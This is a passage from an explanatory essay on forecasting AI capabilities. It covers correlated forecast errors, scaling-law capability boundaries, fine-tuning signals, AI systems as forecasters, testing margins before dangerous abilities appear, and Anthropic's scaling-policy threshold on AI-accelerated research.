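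Bias is much harder to show than the number of questions suggests, because the answers depend on one another. A single improvement, such as training models to reason at length, raises scores in mathematics, science and programming at the same time. If the superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI results in 2022 were right and the results were independent, the chance of all four was about 1 in 32,000. If the results depended completely on one another, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%. The forecasts would still have missed badly, but one surprise of that size is much weaker evidence of bias than four.

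Extra questions soon stop helping when their errors are correlated, as with correlated skills on a benchmark. If the errors on 20 questions have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the average error can be estimated only as precisely as with 1.9 independent questions, and 100 questions are still equivalent to fewer than 2. Asking about more benchmarks in the same year therefore adds very little, and only forecasts from different periods provide more independent tests.

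The direction of forecasters' errors is, by itself, weak evidence of a lasting bias, because there have been few forecast periods. Hypermind's forecasts for 2022 and those of the 2022 tournament were much too low. The survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, and the LEAP forecasts for 2026 were too low again. If forecasts for each of the four periods were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least three would be too low 31% of the time. The periods also overlap, and the acceleration since 2024 affected more than one of them.

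The size of the misses and the information that forecasters had both make bias more likely. The LEAP panel's forecasts for the time horizon matched a pace that models had been exceeding for more than a year. The panel could have avoided that error, but forecasters in 2022 perhaps could not have foreseen reasoning models. Neither error shows that AI progress is unpredictable in principle, since the forecasters who paid closest attention to recent trends were generally more accurate.

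The participants in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, experts expected 0.60 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Assuming faster progress in all technologies would have made these forecasts worse.

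Within AI, too, people can overcorrect. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), some respondents raised their FrontierMath forecasts too far after o3, and Kokotajlo and a colleague's results in the same survey suffered most from forecasts that were too high on RE-Bench. After the February result, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. By November, models were completing tasks of about a working week, or close to 40 hours, which was the top of the range Cotra had given in January.

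## What forecasters can do within the limits

Even without understanding AI any better, forecasters can avoid some errors by choosing a more predictable target and giving a range of outcomes instead of one number. They can also make better use of the evidence they have. People who rely on their forecasts can plan for the error that remains.

### Choosing what to forecast

An average over many tasks is easier to predict than a single task, as long as the tasks don't all succeed and fail together. A score that gives partial credit can reveal progress before a model gets whole answers right. Forecasters can also fix the test procedure in advance, including the prompts, tools, number of attempts and effort setting, because changing the effort setting alone can move a score by far more than the typical error of a good scaling law.

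A more detailed question can also be easier to answer. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of six self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is. Two depend on both, and the other two show no simple pattern.

Suppose the first system completes 95% of trips on straight roads and 8% on winding ones, and five eighths of roads are straight. A forecaster who knows only the average expects a Brier score of 0.23 for a single trip, while one who also knows the type of road expects about 0.06. Users can then keep the system off winding roads. The paper suggests that a team could likewise use a language model's output only when it can predict that the output will be correct.

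However, the most predictable target may not be the one that matters. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam had to convert scores on Epoch's index into time horizons.

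Naam finds that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, so a forecaster would have to predict the gap as well as the benchmark results. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, with a doubling time of 4.3 months, real work would reach each milestone about 22 months after the benchmarks did, and the forecaster could add that delay to the benchmark forecast.

### Forecasting a distribution

When a training run may or may not produce an ability, the average performance across runs describes neither outcome. A better forecast gives the chance that the ability appears and, separately, how well the model will perform if it does.

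Suppose a planned model has a 60% chance of acquiring a skill. If it does, it will score about 80% on a test of that skill, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If it doesn't, it will score about 5%, with a standard deviation of 3. The average is

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 5 = 50

and the variance is

0.6 × 5² + 0.4 × 3² + 0.6 × 0.4 × (80 − 5)² ≈ 1,369

which gives a standard deviation of 37 points. "50, give or take 37" is therefore correct, but it is misleading if readers imagine a bell curve. A bell curve with those values puts about half the probability between 20% and 70%, where the true chance is about 1%.

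The true chance of a score above 70% is about 59%, but the bell curve implies 29%. A forecaster who used the bell curve would have an expected Brier score of 0.33 on that question, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

Almost all of the variance in this calculation comes from not knowing whether the skill will appear, so more research on that question would help most. Predicting the score within each case perfectly would reduce the standard deviation only from 37.0 to 36.7, whereas seeing the skill in a partly trained model would reduce it to about 5. Forecasters can estimate the chance that the skill appears by repeating smaller training runs with different seeds, and can estimate performance from only the runs in which it did.

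### Forecasting what a compute budget can achieve

Outsiders rarely know how a developer will post-train a model, and post-training can change its scores a great deal. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore forecasts how good a model with a given amount of pretraining compute could become. Its "capability boundary" is the score that 98% of post-trained models with that compute do not exceed. The paper uses this threshold instead of the single best score because the data contain many outliers.

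They used scores for about 5,000 existing models, mostly from a public leaderboard of open models, and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. For each of six tests, they fitted the S-shaped curve

q(C) = y₀ + L/(1 + exp(−(a + b × log₁₀C)))

Here C is pretraining compute, y₀ is the bottom of the curve and y₀ + L is the ceiling. To put the curve near the top of the scores, rather than through the middle as an ordinary fit would, the team penalized it 49 times as much for each point a score was above it as for each point a score was below it. About 2% of the models then score above the best-fitting curve.

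| Test | Boundary at 10²⁴ calculations | Did the boundary hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Less well |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH, hardest level | 53.9% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Yes |

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next, usually about three months later. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Across all six, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

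These errors are large relative to the 2% of models that should exceed the boundary. An error of 2 percentage points can mean that 4% exceed it. The test also covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it did not show whether the curve holds for larger models.

Curves fitted to the leaderboard still lay above the best scores of models released up to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. The main exceptions were on MATH, where the boundary had risen mostly for models with a lot of compute.

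A separate analysis estimated attainable scores from model size and release date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attainable MATH score rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while the attainable MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%. The MMLU-Pro rise is compatible with the stable boundary in the table, because later models of the same size may have trained on much more text and so used more compute. But the table's MATH figure is probably too low for a new model.

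A boundary is most useful to someone who wants to know how capable a model could become, such as a regulator deciding which training runs to examine. On MATH and IFEval, pretrained models scored far below the boundary, so their scores would have been a poor guide to what post-training could achieve. A developer planning one model learns less from the boundary, because most models fall short of it. A new training method could also raise the boundary without warning.

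Zhang and colleagues' sampling method can keep the boundary up to date with much less testing. It favours the measurements that reduce uncertainty most for the budget they use, as does Lourie and colleagues' rule for dividing a budget among small experiments. The method recovered nearly the same curves as full testing with about 20% of the budget, and with 5% on GPQA and MuSR.

### Early signals from fine-tuning

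These curves are of little use for predicting an ability that no existing model shows. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed a way to find early signs of such an ability. They found that fine-tuning models on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller model size, and that more fine-tuning data lowers that size further.

Suppose an ability first appears at 1 billion parameters when developers fine-tune on 10,000 examples, at 2 billion with 1,000 examples and at 4 billion with 100. If the pattern continues, the ability should appear at about 8 billion parameters with 10 examples, few enough to fit in a prompt. The developers can make this forecast without training a model larger than 4 billion parameters.

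Snell and colleagues tested the idea on four benchmarks, including MMLU and the math word problems of GSM8K. Larger open models already had these abilities, so the researchers could check forecasts made from small models. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would do better than chance. Training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so a fourfold increase corresponds to roughly ten months' notice.

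Later research has mostly examined what existing models can do after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 scaling law that predicts a model's score after fine-tuning from the amount of data, and a 2025 study by Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues that measures latent abilities. This work helps establish what a model could do with a little more training, but it doesn't extend the forecast to much larger models.

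The method also needs examples of the task done correctly. Developers have plenty of these for school mathematics but none for an unsolved research problem. If the ability depends on the random seed, they would have to repeat the fine-tuning several times.

### Combining growth curves and updating them

Forecasters who cannot tell which growth curve is right can give each one a weight. The combined forecast should then be wider than the forecast from any single curve. Suppose a forecaster considers three possibilities for the next two years, each with a standard deviation of 1 doubling:

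| Assumption | Weight | Expected doublings in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ability doubles every 7 months | 30% | 3.4 |
| Ability doubles every 4.3 months | 50% | 5.6 |
| Progress accelerates | 20% | 8.0 |

The average across the curves is 5.4 doublings. Disagreement between the curves adds 2.5 to the variance of 1 within each curve, so the standard deviation is √3.5, or about 1.9 doublings. Using only the middle curve would give a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 24-fold to 96-fold growth, while combining the curves widens it to about 12-fold to 160-fold.

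Forecasts can go out of date quickly. By early March, Cotra considered the January forecast of METR's time horizon much too conservative because a new model had reached about 12 hours.

Updating the starting point can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to doubling times of 7 and 4.3 months and averages the number of doublings each implies. A forecast that starts from 5 hours in November 2025 gives about 24 hours for November 2026. One that starts from 12 hours in February 2026 gives about 39 hours for the same date. By then, models could complete tasks that take about a working week, so the update would have removed most of the error. This was partly luck, because the February result was very uncertain and METR later changed its tasks.

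The February result should have had much less effect on the weights. Over two and a half months, the slower curve predicts 0.36 doublings and the faster one 0.58, while the measured increase was 1.26. If a single result has a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, that increase is only 1.3 times as likely under the faster curve as under the slower one, so the faster curve's weight rises from 50% to 57%.

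Some forecasters now update within days. After METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August, the one who expected the fastest progress had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. In November, they all expected this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors.

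Forecasters who update frequently may overreact to noise, but their revisions also reveal bias. If they expect the next piece of evidence to shorten their timelines on average, they should shorten them now. A long series of revisions in the same direction suggests that they have been updating too little each time.

### AI forecasters

Updating forecasts often is becoming cheap because AI systems can do much of the work. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a system that took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance of halving the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. It estimated 7%, citing 212 sources. A second system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. At $8 per forecast, updating 100 forecasts every week would cost about $42,000 a year.

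The best AI systems are now close to the best people at forecasting ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, uses questions from prediction markets and questions about data such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

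That comparison has weaknesses. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with new AI systems. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse on market questions than the market prices they had been given. None did clearly better than those prices after allowing for the number of comparisons.

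Metaculus provides a more direct test, because its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same new questions. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the people did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026. That difference is far too small to show which team was better (p = 0.935), though people took the top four individual places.

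Researchers had predicted this progress fairly well. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. Four months before the central date, the institute reported that models had likely reached parity.

AI forecasters are less accurate on questions about AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one in September. Averaging more forecasters cannot correct an error they all share, and adding weak forecasters can make the average worse. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08,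 compared with −0.26 for a team of the best ten.

AI systems are also weak on conditional questions, and capability forecasts often depend on conditions, such as how much compute a company buys. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on such questions. The institute is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same saved position with one thing changed. They can then see what the change causes, which they usually can't do in the real world.

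Better forecasters can remove bias, find overlooked evidence and choose better statistical models. They cannot know the result of a random draw before it happens. In the earlier example, a perfect forecaster would still give the model a 60% chance of acquiring the skill. Forecasters also cannot describe a discovery before anyone makes it, or locate a sharp break in a trend using only scores that show no sign of it. An AI system that made the discovery itself would be doing the research, so its forecast would come at the same time as the new method.

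### Safety margins and repeated tests

Developers can allow for forecasting errors by putting safeguards in place before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The safety margin they need depends on how often they test.

Suppose an ability doubles every 4 months, random variation has a standard deviation of half a doubling per month, and each test has a measurement error of half a doubling. If developers test every t months and want no more than a 5% chance that a model is past the dangerous level at the next test, they need a margin of

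0.25t + 1.645 × √(0.25t + 0.25) doublings

The first term is the expected growth between tests, and the second covers random variation and measurement error.

| Time between tests | Margin in doublings | Act when ability is below the dangerous level by a factor of | Average time before the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.4 | 2.7 | 6 months |
| 3 months | 2.4 | 5.3 | 10 months |
| 6 months | 3.7 | 12.8 | 15 months |

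More frequent tests allow a much smaller margin, but the margin must also cover the time needed to build safeguards. If developers test every three months and take another three months to build safeguards, they need the margin in the last row.

Testing on a fixed calendar could miss a large training run that finishes between tests. Testing after a set increase in compute would catch that run, but it could miss an older model that has improved through better tools or post-training. Testing whenever either the time limit or the compute limit is reached covers more cases. The tests must also bring out the model's full ability, because otherwise the margin looks larger than it is.

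### Acting on expected capabilities

If safeguards take a long time to prepare, it may be too late to start when a test detects a dangerous ability. A threshold can instead apply as soon as a developer expects the ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, includes a threshold of this kind. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026.

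The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 in February, describing the threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling either the pace at which AI improves or researchers' productivity, as Anthropic acknowledged when it clarified the definition in version 3.1. The two can differ greatly, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

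Under the current rule, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains, Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely.

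On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. The company reached this conclusion from its expectations for later models and the general pace of its progress, not from observations of the models it already had. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the filing concerned the company's future research.

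Anthropic's experience shows why a rule based only on observation can be too slow. Faster research shows up in benchmark scores only after it has produced better models, and Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it had happened. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated that the figures in the unredacted report implied 1.97. No available measurement could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule triggered by an observed doubling would have depended largely on noise.

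However, it is harder for outsiders to check what a company expects. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also withheld forecasts for future models that METR had seen. A company could be equally vague in declaring that it expects no problem. Companies could make such judgements easier to check, without publishing commercial secrets, by recording dated probabilities with an outside evaluator who could score them later.

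A threshold is also of little use unless it leads to action. Anthropic's plans include recording critical development work, using AI to look for concerning behaviour by people or AI systems, and researching security and alignment. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications".

### The cost of caution

Wide margins can lead developers to introduce safeguards long before they are needed. In the example with tests every six months, they would do so 15 months early on average, and might delay useful products or fall behind less careful competitors. Anthropic separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. People who dislike a precaution can also use a wide forecast as an excuse for doing nothing, by pointing out that the danger may be years away.

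A rough forecast can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $500 million. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 10/500, or 2%. A forecaster who can say only that the chance is between 5% and 40% has given enough information to decide. If the precaution cost $100 million, the break-even chance would be 20%, which is inside that range, and it would be worth paying for better evidence.

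Developers can also reduce the burden of precautions by taking them in stages. They can start with frequent tests and preparations, which take relatively few resources, and delay a release only when the evidence becomes stronger. In the earlier example, testing monthly instead of every six months would let them introduce the main safeguards about nine months later with the same 5% risk.

A forecast can express wide uncertainty and still be specific enough to score. "There is a 30% chance that a model will pass this test by June" can be scored along with many similar forecasts, whereas "AI may soon help people carry out cyberattacks" can never be clearly wrong. It is better to score predictions of abilities than predictions of harm, because precautions may prevent the harm. If a model passes the test and developers' safeguards then prevent an attack, the capability forecast was still useful.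 Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on what developers and governments choose to do.
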